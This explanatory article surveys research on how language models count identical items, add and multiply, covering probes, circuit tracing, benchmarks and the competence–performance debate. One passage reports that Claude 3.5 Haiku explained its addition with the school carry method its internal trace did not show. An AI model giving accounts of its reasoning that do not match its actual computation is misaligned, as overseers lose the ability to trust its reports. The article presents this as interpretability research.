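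They describe each model by its counting capacity, the sequence length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. To calculate it, they assume that the probability of an exact answer is $p_1$ up to some length $\tau$ and $p_2$ beyond it:

$$P(\text{exact answer at length } L) = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } L \le \tau \\ p_2 & \text{if } L > \tau \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2} > p_2.$$

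The counting capacity is the value of $\tau$ that makes the observed series of right and wrong answers most probable. If a model is wrong at 31 items, right from 32 to 50, and almost always wrong after that, its counting capacity is 50. Guessing does little to raise the figure, because a near miss is scored as wrong.

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning. Every model whose limit they could establish eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Their results do not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

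| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43 | 42 |

The median model stopped counting after 0.045% of its context window, the longest text it can accept, so the size of the window does not explain these limits. Between the models of 2023 and those of 2026, the median counting capacity rose from 35 to 56, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Newer models sometimes count much worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but its successor, Opus 4.7, which has the same price, could count only to 158.

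Accuracy drops sharply at the limit. In repeated tests, Claude Fable 5 was still about 80% accurate at 313 items but had fallen to 20% by 345. In most of the models the researchers retested, the limit moved by only a few percent. But a single test can be off by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

The wrong answers also follow patterns. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors, and in 32 of them its answer was exactly 100 too low. When asked for the answer in words, it would write "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so the mistake did not come from writing digits. When asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 trials, at lengths up to 479. The model had often kept the count correct modulo 100 but got the hundreds wrong. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred in its written working. Other models' errors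 included certain round numbers that they repeatedly gave whatever the true count was.

### Why written working seldom helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in counting capacity was zero, even though reasoning lets a model write down a running total. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Seven of the 77 gained more than half their original capacity, and two lost more than a third. Some models reached their output limit, but when the researchers quadrupled the limit for those models, the median change rose only from zero to one item.

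Language models have trouble counting identical items, apparently because a running tally doesn't show which item they have reached. A person counting pebbles can move each one aside, but a model that writes "40 so far" can't mark the fortieth "a", which looks exactly like the forty-first.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In 434 of 697 transcripts that ended in a wrong answer, the answer did not follow from any working shown. Many models copied out the sequence and then counted the copy, which no longer matched the original. One counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual string. Another stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count". That was correct, so it must have got the number some other way. However, some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the real working may have been longer.

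Models do far better when each step has its own recognizable text. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of 89, but it could follow a chain of about 300 links, in which one word points to another, and apply 320 listed additions and subtractions to a running total without losing its place. It can therefore carry out a long procedure while keeping a number up to date.

A model with tools could count the items exactly using a one-line Python program, but it might have to copy the sequence into the program first. When Dai and Fan tested copying, Claude Sonnet 5 made exact copies of up to 448 items and Gemini 3.7 Flash of up to 420. Longer copies had items missing or repeated. A program that reads the original text directly would avoid these errors.

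Dai and Fan suspect that counting capacity measures a broader ability to keep a summary of everything that has happened so far when no single piece of the text records it. They found that models with higher capacities tend to complete longer tasks, as measured by the research organization METR. This held across 24 models even after they adjusted for general ability, with a correlation of 0.74. There are large exceptions. Claude Opus 4, for example, counts about four times as far as GPT-5.2, but the tasks it can complete are less than a third as long. Nobody has shown that better counting would make a model better at long tasks.

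### Reading the count inside a model

A model that gives a wrong count may never have worked out the right one, or it may have had the right one internally and failed to use it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with linear probes. At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. A probe estimates the count as

$$\hat{n} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where the researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit sequences whose length they know. They then test the formula on lengths they left out. If it still works, that layer contains information about the count.

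Dai and Fan probed six open-weight models. Within each model's counting capacity, the best early-layer estimate, rounded to a whole number, was exactly right between 69% and 96% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points. Beyond that capacity, no layer held a reliable exact count. The early-layer estimate still rose with the true count in five of the six models, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 for each extra item. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. The early layers kept a rough signal of size, but the later layers did not turn it into a correct answer.

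A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers changed the internal states to see whether the answers would change:

1. They altered the count that the probe read at the end of the prompt. The answer almost never changed.
2. They shifted the count at every item in the sequence, about halfway through the network. In three of the six models the answer moved in the same direction, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift.
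3. In those three models, they replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a sequence of a different length. Suppose a model has read 20 items, receives states from a 30-item sequence, and then reads 5 more. If it relies on the transplanted states, it should answer 35 instead of 25. The three models gave exactly the predicted number in 10 of 13 cases, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18.

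In these three models, the count builds up along the sequence and the model uses it to answer. For the other three, the evidence shows only that a count is present. In a sequence of identical items, the count equals the length, so a probe might be detecting only the length. The researchers checked this by mixing in other symbols and found they could read the count and the length separately.

Other studies from 2026 found a similar gap between internal states and answers in older models. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count ten repetitions of "apple". The smallest Llama model always answered 8, and a larger one always answered 14. A probe could track the count almost perfectly through nearly every layer of the smallest Llama model. In the fourteenth of its sixteen layers, one component changed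 the leading candidate from 12 to 8, and switching that component off changed the answer. Venkatesh concludes that the component overwrites a correct count, but the leading candidate before the change was 12, not 10. Putting commas between the words corrected the larger Llama model's answer.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested how well models with 2 to 9 billion parameters count letters within words. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3. The models had to answer immediately and did little better than guessing. Using probes, the researchers still found information about the count in the early and middle layers, but components near the end of the network made the right answer less likely.

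*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same lists of 3 to 15 items and found that their failures do not all have the same cause. One Qwen model counted every list of 10 items correctly but only 5% of lists of 11, because it tended to replace odd counts with nearby even ones. A Llama model usually counted too low. When the models were wrong, a probe of their internal activations could still recover the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Adjusting a late component corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-number errors in two Qwen models, but only about 5% in a Gemma model with the same tendency. In one of the Qwen models, the adjustment also broke more answers than it fixed.

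Tokenization does not explain these list errors. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish between the depth of a model's understanding and its hold. On short lists, the models often have a good internal count that doesn't control the answer, which is a problem of hold. With hundreds of identical items, the internal count itself becomes inexact, so the answer would be unreliable even if the count did control it.

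### Keeping track of a line

Internal counting can work well when a rough count is enough. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line, work out how many more will fit, and compare that with the length of the next word. It could do this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

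The model builds the character count from the lengths of the tokens. Internally, it represents each count as a point on a twisting curve, with nearby counts at nearby points. It represents the line width on a second curve. Attention heads, components that combine information from different places in the text, line up the two curves and respond when the count approaches the width. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it expects to write next.

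Gurnee and colleagues changed this count to confirm that the model uses it. In one example, they replaced the internal count for a 42-character line with a different one, which changed whether the model started a new line. The count is approximate, with a typical probe error of about five characters. That is often accurate enough to decide whether a word fits, but not to tell 316 a's from 317.

Training probably explains part of the difference. Text with fixed line widths is common, and a model that tracks the width can predict the next token better, but hardly any text contains 317 a's followed by the number 317. How the quantity has to be computed may matter too. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar curves in three smaller open-weight models, using tasks such as tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. Clean curves appeared when a model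 could compute the quantity from nearby tokens. Tasks that required combining information from different positions produced messier results.

### Short lists and partial totals

In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) showed models three worked examples, then asked them to count the items in lists of up to 20 letters or words. A Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters was right 78% of the time, one with 4 billion 96%, and one with 9 billion 100%. Larger models also scored at or near 100%. These scores are much higher than those Ait Hou and colleagues found using older models and no examples.

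The same models can have trouble finding an item by its position, even in a list they can count. A person who can count four letters can also point to the third. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the second-to-last of four letters, it picked the wrong one 27% of the time. Reasoning helped the larger models they tested with it, and raised one Qwen3.6 model's accuracy on questions about position from 63% to 94%.

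Writing down partial totals can also help a model count higher, though not reliably. In two of the open-weight models that Dai and Fan probed, reasoning raised counting capacity by 64% and 113%. Both models went through the sequence again in writing and noted subtotals. A third model's capacity fell by 40% because it rechecked its first total by recounting in groups until it ran out of tokens.

### What an abstract counter would do

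Three sheep, three bells and three copies of the letter "a" have the same number. A counter that worked on abstract items would therefore do equally well with any symbol, as long as it could tell where one item ended and the next began. Dai and Fan tested this by changing the symbol or the separator:

| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
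| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 59 | 50 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is very far from counting abstractly. Replacing commas with section signs reduces its counting capacity by almost 90%, although the number of items is the same and equally easy for a person to see. The number of tokens explains very little of this drop. Gemini 3.7 Flash comes closer, since section signs make no real difference to its capacity, but using spaces still reduces it by more than a third.

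A model that counts far with one symbol usually counts far with the others, so the models don't have a completely separate skill for each symbol, either. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between the models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (measured on a logarithmic scale). The choice of symbol and separator accounted for 6%, and the rest came from chance and from how particular models did with particular combinations. Among the six open-weight models, whose capacities were more alike, the shares were much closer, at 39% for the model and 30% for the symbol and separator.

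A model that counted abstractly would also ignore items it had not been asked to count. When Dai and Fan mixed other symbols into the sequence, the six open-weight models gave the exact count between 10% and 48% of the time, even when the count was well within their capacity on uniform sequences.

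## How do language models add and multiply?

Long addition should be easier for a language model than counting identical letters, because the digits vary from column to column and help the model keep its place. In one recent test, the best models made no mistakes in addition until the numbers had hundreds of digits, as long as they could write out their working. Without working, even a strong model can get a three-digit multiplication wrong. Researchers have examined the internal workings of several smaller models to see whether they add by following a general rule, combining rough methods or looking answers up, and have found some of each.

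### Accuracy by number of digits

A model that must reply with only the answer can do very little calculation. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, gave GPT-5.2 every multiplication of two whole numbers in order of size, starting from 1 × 1. It got everything right up to 126 × 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. Small models make mistakes with much smaller numbers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, asked five of them for immediate answers to 16,991 multiplications. Google's Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of the problems with two-digit numbers and 2.6% of those with three-digit numbers.

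A chain of thought helps models multiply far more than it helps them add. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) scored models on the first 15 digits of each answer. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions and 14.2% of multiplications right. With maximal reasoning, it got 98.4% and 97.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less on multiplication, going from 20.6% to 42.2%.

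Models have improved a lot since then. In an informal check by the GitHub user sanand0 (*LLM Mental Math*, 2025), no model could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789 in May 2025. By June 2026, three models got it right five times out of five. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) set a harder test, with 20 problems at each length and a limit of 32,768 output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon solved every multiplication problem, up to 20-digit numbers, and every addition problem shorter than 300 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones. Open-weight models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens.

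Running code removes most of the difficulty. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding numbers of 1 to 100 digits. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed near 100% accuracy. It still made some mistakes because it either didn't run any code or miscopied the program's output.

| How the model answers | Model | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Llama-3.1-8B | Sums of numbers up to 99 | 98% |
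| At once | Gemma 4 E2B | Products of two 2-digit numbers | 40% |
| At once | Gemma 4 E2B | Products of two 3-digit numbers | 2.6% |
| At once | GPT-5.2 | Products of numbers up to 126 | 100% |
| Chain of thought | GPT-6.1 Sol | Products of 2- to 20-digit numbers | 100% |
| Chain of thought | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits | 92.5% |
| Chain of thought | Claude Opus 5.5 | Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits | 90% |
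| Chain of thought | Gemini 4 Argon | Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits | 67.5% |
| Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sums of 1 to 100 digits | Close to 100% |

### How long sums go wrong

Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in addition, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, where the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For example, 555,555 plus 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the left gives 1,790,115. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so leftover tokens of one or two digits probably cause some of its misalignments.

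The other kind of mistake is a close carry, where the digits in a column add up to 9 and the model carries a 1 anyway, or they add up to 10 and it carries nothing. Someone using the school rule has no more reason to slip at 9 or 10 than at 3 or 17. Mistakes that cluster around the threshold look more like rounding errors. Bolton and colleagues describe earlier work that explains addition errors as noise pushing the model's estimate of the carry over a boundary.

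Carrying is difficult for a language model because it writes the leftmost digit first. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of a problem can change the first digit of the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that three versions of a model scored 96.8% to 100% when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the problem just looked as if it would produce a long chain of carries. Some of the long-chain problems were less varied, so the models may have recognized a familiar pattern instead of following the carry.

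Suppose a model got each digit wrong 1% of the time, whatever the length of the sum. It would get 61% of 50-digit sums right and 37% of 100-digit sums. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on addition and two other repetitive tasks, without tools, and rejected it for every model. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short problems and then collapsed. They fitted it with

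$$\text{accuracy}(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right),$$

where $N$ is the length, $\beta_0$ is the basic error rate and $\alpha$ is how much that rate grows with each extra digit. A constant error rate would mean $\alpha = 1$, but the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Other formulas fitted about as well, so the collapse is better established than this particular equation.

Bie and colleagues, however, found that several models' close-carry errors occurred almost independently of one another. Both results can be right, because Bie and colleagues looked at sums with the same number of close carries, while Hou and colleagues compared sums of different lengths. A longer sum could raise the risk of an error in every column, even if an error in one column doesn't affect the risk in the others. Either way, these models don't add long numbers by repeating one step with fixed reliability.

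### Adding on a circle

Researchers understand learned arithmetic best in networks much smaller than language models. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer network added modulo 113, the case that Beckmann and Queloz use to illustrate principled understanding. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started, the network gets the remainder after division by 113 without dividing.

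Addition modulo 7 can be done with angles by dividing a circle into seven equal steps of about 51.4° each. To compute 5 + 4, 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. These add up to 462.9°, which is 102.9° more than a full turn. The extra 102.9° is two steps, so the answer is 2.

The network then has to choose between the possible answers. It gives each candidate $c$ a score based on

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

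where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number that sets how many steps apart consecutive numbers sit on the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a + b - c$ is a multiple of $p$, which happens only for the right answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
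| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score 0.998, and a little noise could erase the difference. Nanda's network used five values of $k$ together, which widens the gap because a wrong answer that scores well for one value tends to score badly for another.

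The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combines them using the identity $\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. This rule is general in the sense that it gives the right answer for pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. But it only covers adding the numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, and the network would have to be trained again to add modulo 114.

### From memorizing to a rule

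Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon memorized those sums, getting all of them right but almost all the others wrong. For thousands more rounds of training, little seemed to change. Then its accuracy on the other sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after going on vacation and forgetting to stop a training run.

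The jump was less sudden inside the network, where the circular method had been developing gradually alongside the memorized answers. Training also penalized large parameters, and the circular method could work with smaller ones than a table of separate answers needed. Eventually the memorized answers faded, and accuracy on new sums rose. Accuracy on the training sums would have been 100% both before and after the change, so only sums held back from training could reveal the difference.

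Sato found hints of a similar change in full-size models, but with increasing model size instead of over the course of training. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on a multiplication had a correlation of 0.27 with how often related material occurred in a large collection of web text. In the largest, the correlation was 0.04. The mistakes also changed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 42 for 1 × 21, which looks like a faulty memory. A 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 for 34 × 29, which is 986. Sato interprets this as a carrying error and concludes that larger models rely less on memorization. However, the largest models got 98.6% of these multiplications right, so the correlation might have fallen partly because there were few mistakes left to predict.

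### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something like the circular method in three language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Inside the models, each number $a$ has a position on a line and an angle on each of four circles:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

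A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. The circles work like dials that go around once every $T$ numbers. On the dial with period 10, 36 is at six-tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine-tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, so the dial points to 5, the last digit of the sum. The dial with period 2 shows that the sum is odd. On the dial with period 100, the sum is at 0.95 of a turn, which is 95. Neighbouring numbers on this dial are only 3.6° apart, so noise could easily turn 95 into 94 or 96, but the dials with shorter periods rule those out.

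To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum such as $a' + b$, replaced the internal state for $a'$ with a helix calculated for $a$, and measured how far the model's output shifted toward $a + b$. In GPT-J this worked about 86% as well as transplanting the complete internal state. For multiplying by 1.5 it worked only 66% as well, so multiplication must depend partly on something else. They also found that in GPT-J a few attention heads bring both helices to the place where the answer will appear, the middle layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into a number.

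Adding with dials is a general rule, but these models apply it imprecisely, and GPT-J got only 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right. The finding also covers only numbers that a model reads as a single token. To add 300-digit numbers, a model has to add many pieces, keep them aligned and carry between them, and the helix doesn't explain how.

The dials also depend on the base in which people choose to write numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to add six-digit numbers in different bases. In base 10, the researchers could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly from the model's internal state. In base 15, they could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. They explain that a last digit in these bases splits into independent parts. In base 10, for instance, an odd number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 must end in 3. A last digit in base 16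 doesn't split this way, because 16 is not the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, and in that base the researchers did no better than guessing.

### A bag of heuristics

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in the same three models and concluded instead, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), that the models do arithmetic without a general algorithm. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a first number within a certain range or an answer with a certain remainder, and make a group of answers more likely. No single neuron determines the answer, but the right one usually gets the most combined support. They called this a "bag of heuristics". For 36 + 59, a neuron that favours answers in the nineties and another that favours answers ending in 5 would together pick out 95.

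On this account, a model adds using a collection of patterns. It can handle sums it has not seen if enough of the patterns apply, but it will fail when too few do, so it is not guaranteed to work for every pair of numbers.

The disagreement is partly about whether to study neurons individually or together. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 is a heuristic on its own, but it could also be one part of the dial with period 10. To decide between the two accounts, researchers need to know whether the neurons fit together systematically.

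### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. Although it represents the months on a circle, it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps around that circle, the way Nanda's network would.

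The researchers showed this by moving internal states between prompts. When they put the state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, occasionally 114, and never a month. When they put the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February". The same mechanism handles weekdays and hours.

The model's addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons of that type. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the neurons in each group jointly indicate the correct angle on their dial. Two of the neurons handle parity (odd or even), and without them the model put more probability on neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

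So neurons that look like separate heuristics can together carry out a common procedure, which the model uses for several subjects. But Llama got only 82% of the questions about months right when the offset was no more than twelve, and most of its mistakes came when the answer had to pass December. It had often added correctly even when its answer was wrong. The transplant revealed the right sum for 63% of the months questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October. Queloz and Beckmann would call this a weak hold.

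Feucht and colleagues report that the same model, Llama, can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. To a mathematician, counting months and adding modulo 12 are the same thing, just as the rotations of a square are the same group as the remainders modulo 4. Llama uses the same addition for months and explicit arithmetic, but the step that reduces 14 to 2 for months apparently doesn't carry over. The researchers didn't study how Llama performs that step, but it may well have learned a separate conversion for each cycle from calendars and clocks.

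### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=". They built an easier-to-interpret substitute for the model's components, mapped how its parts influenced one another, and checked the result by altering the original model.

To add 36 and 59, Claude used parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer from rough values of the two numbers, something like 36 plus nearly 60, and arrived at about 92. Another used only the last digits. It contained a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Neither path alone gave the answer, but 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5, and Claude answered 95.

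The last-digit path is a small table, since there are only a hundred pairs of last digits. Combined with the other path's estimate, it works for many more sums than the table has entries. If the estimate were off by more than five or so, the answer would be wrong by ten, though its last digit would still be right. The component for 6 and 9 also became active in ordinary text where the next number depended on such an addition, for example when Claude had to predict the year of a journal volume from the volume number.

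When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They had found no such procedure in the trace. They suggested that Claude had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic by predicting the right digits. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for making its explanations match its calculations.

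Claude's explanation is therefore good evidence that it knows the school method, but hardly any evidence of how it reached 95. This matters for Skemp's distinction between rules with and without reasons, because a teacher who got the same answer and explanation from a pupil would conclude that the pupil had carried the one and knew why. Claude's answer and reason are both correct, but the reason played little part in producing the answer. A model's account of its own thinking could be wrong in the same way on a harder problem, where nobody has a trace to compare it with. This example is a single sum in a small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

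If Claude wrote out 6 + 9 = 15 and the carried 1 in a chain of thought before answering, the carrying could contribute to the result. But each written step still requires a calculation that isn't written down. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B using long multiplication for 62 × 79. The model correctly wrote the partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. The written steps show that the mistake was in the addition, but not what caused it.

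### Multiplication, and a table that is also a rule

Researchers know less about how models multiply. The work grows quickly with the number of digits, and accuracy falls as the work increases. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* estimates this work by multiplying the total number of digits in a problem by the number of nonzero digits, and found that accuracy was often near zero when the product exceeded 100. For two five-digit numbers without zeros, the product is 100.

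Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B multiplied incorrectly, its answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. So the model seems to have computed the approximate size of the answer and the parity of the digit without computing the digit itself. This fits the idea that it tracks separate properties of a number, some more reliably than others. However, Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such tendency in their errors, so different models may well use different combinations of methods.

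A small network can learn to multiply, but ordinary training may not teach it to. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes networks of two to twelve layers that all stayed below 1% accuracy when multiplying two four-digit numbers. They failed because they never learned to store intermediate results and retrieve them for later digits. When the researchers added one training objective, a two-layer network reached 99% accuracy, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*. It had learned to save partial products and look them up again.

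*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) counts a model as carrying out an arithmetic procedure faithfully only if it also gets the right answers for numbers longer than those in its training. Mohsenvand built a system that meets this standard by training Qwen3.5-0.8B on a table of single steps and using an ordinary program to run them in sequence. The table has 2,446 cases, covering addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Addition needs 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 of them, because a column has two entries, each a digit or a blank, and may or may not have a carry. The program gives the model one case at a time, records its output and moves to the next.

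The model's input is only the current case, so the length of the number can't affect its answer. Mohsenvand proved in Lean that if the model gets all the listed cases right, every step it performs will be right for numbers of any length. After this training it got all 2,446 cases right, up from 12 before, and it solved all 220 problems in the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol and the others. So a table can be enough for a general rule if something applies it in the right order. Here an ordinary program does that, so the model has only part of the rule.

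When a model writes a chain of thought, each step can depend on everything it has written so far, and a finite set of tests can no longer guarantee that it adds correctly. Mohsenvand proved that, whatever sums we choose, someone could construct a system of this kind that passes them all and fails on a longer one. Testing GPT-6.1 Sol on more sums can therefore strengthen the evidence that it has a general method for addition, but can't prove it. To prove it, researchers would have to work out the method by examining the model's internal computations, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition modulo 113.

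## Does bad arithmetic show a lack of mathematical understanding?

A common argument goes from the counting failures to a much larger conclusion:

1. Anyone who understands what a number is can count.
2. Language models lose count of a few hundred identical letters.
3. So language models don't understand what a number is.
4. The rest of mathematics builds on numbers, so they don't understand that either.

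Step 2 is well established. Step 1 is false if "can count" means "always counts correctly", because people who understand numbers sometimes miscount. Step 4 is doubtful because some people who can no longer add 2 and 3 can still do algebra.

### Losing count of 300 marks

An adult who tries to count 300 identical marks printed close together on a page, by eye and without pointing or using a pencil, will probably lose their place and get the total wrong. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks the concept of number. They still know that each mark counts once, that the last number they reach is the total, and that one more mark would make the total one larger.

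In the terms Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965, this person's performance is bad but their competence is intact. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of long nested sentences, which native speakers often can't follow because they run out of memory, even though they know the grammar. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

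Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to do a task correctly under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that a model knows things the way people do. They think researchers are quick to suspect that a model with a good score lacks competence, but rarely consider that a model with a bad score might have it.

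A competent model can score badly for several reasons. The test may require a skill unrelated to its subject. The model may be unable to do enough computation, for example because it can't write out its working. Or another mechanism may interfere, as memorized answers did for a while in Nanda's small network.

### When an excuse is fair

People could use this distinction to excuse any failure. Firestone describes two cases that show how to prevent that. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. Psychologists tested this by showing babies puppet shows in which some objects floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, so they seemed to know that unsupported objects fall, and the excuse was justified.

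Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To find out, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and his vocal tract couldn't explain that failure because signing doesn't use it.

Both excuses involved a particular obstacle that researchers could remove to see what happened. If an excuse involves no particular obstacle, or if its defenders propose a new one each time researchers remove the last, no result could count against it.

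To excuse a failure, the obstacle must also be separate from the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these puzzles but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly. Trouble with counting is a reasonable excuse in a test of analogies, but not in a test of counting.

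Dai and Fan tested several possible explanations for the counting failures. If models failed only because they couldn't write out their reasoning, letting them do so should help. It did help when the models had to keep track of four objects that repeatedly swapped places. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer series of swaps, and the median improvement was a factor of 4.6. But counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07.

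However, a model can't cross off items as a person with a pencil can. Firestone recommends giving people the same limitations as the machine. For example, some image-recognition systems, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, give a patch of visual noise the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from a few of the same labels tended to agree with the systems. For counting, a fair comparison would let people write on a separate sheet but not touch the page with the marks.

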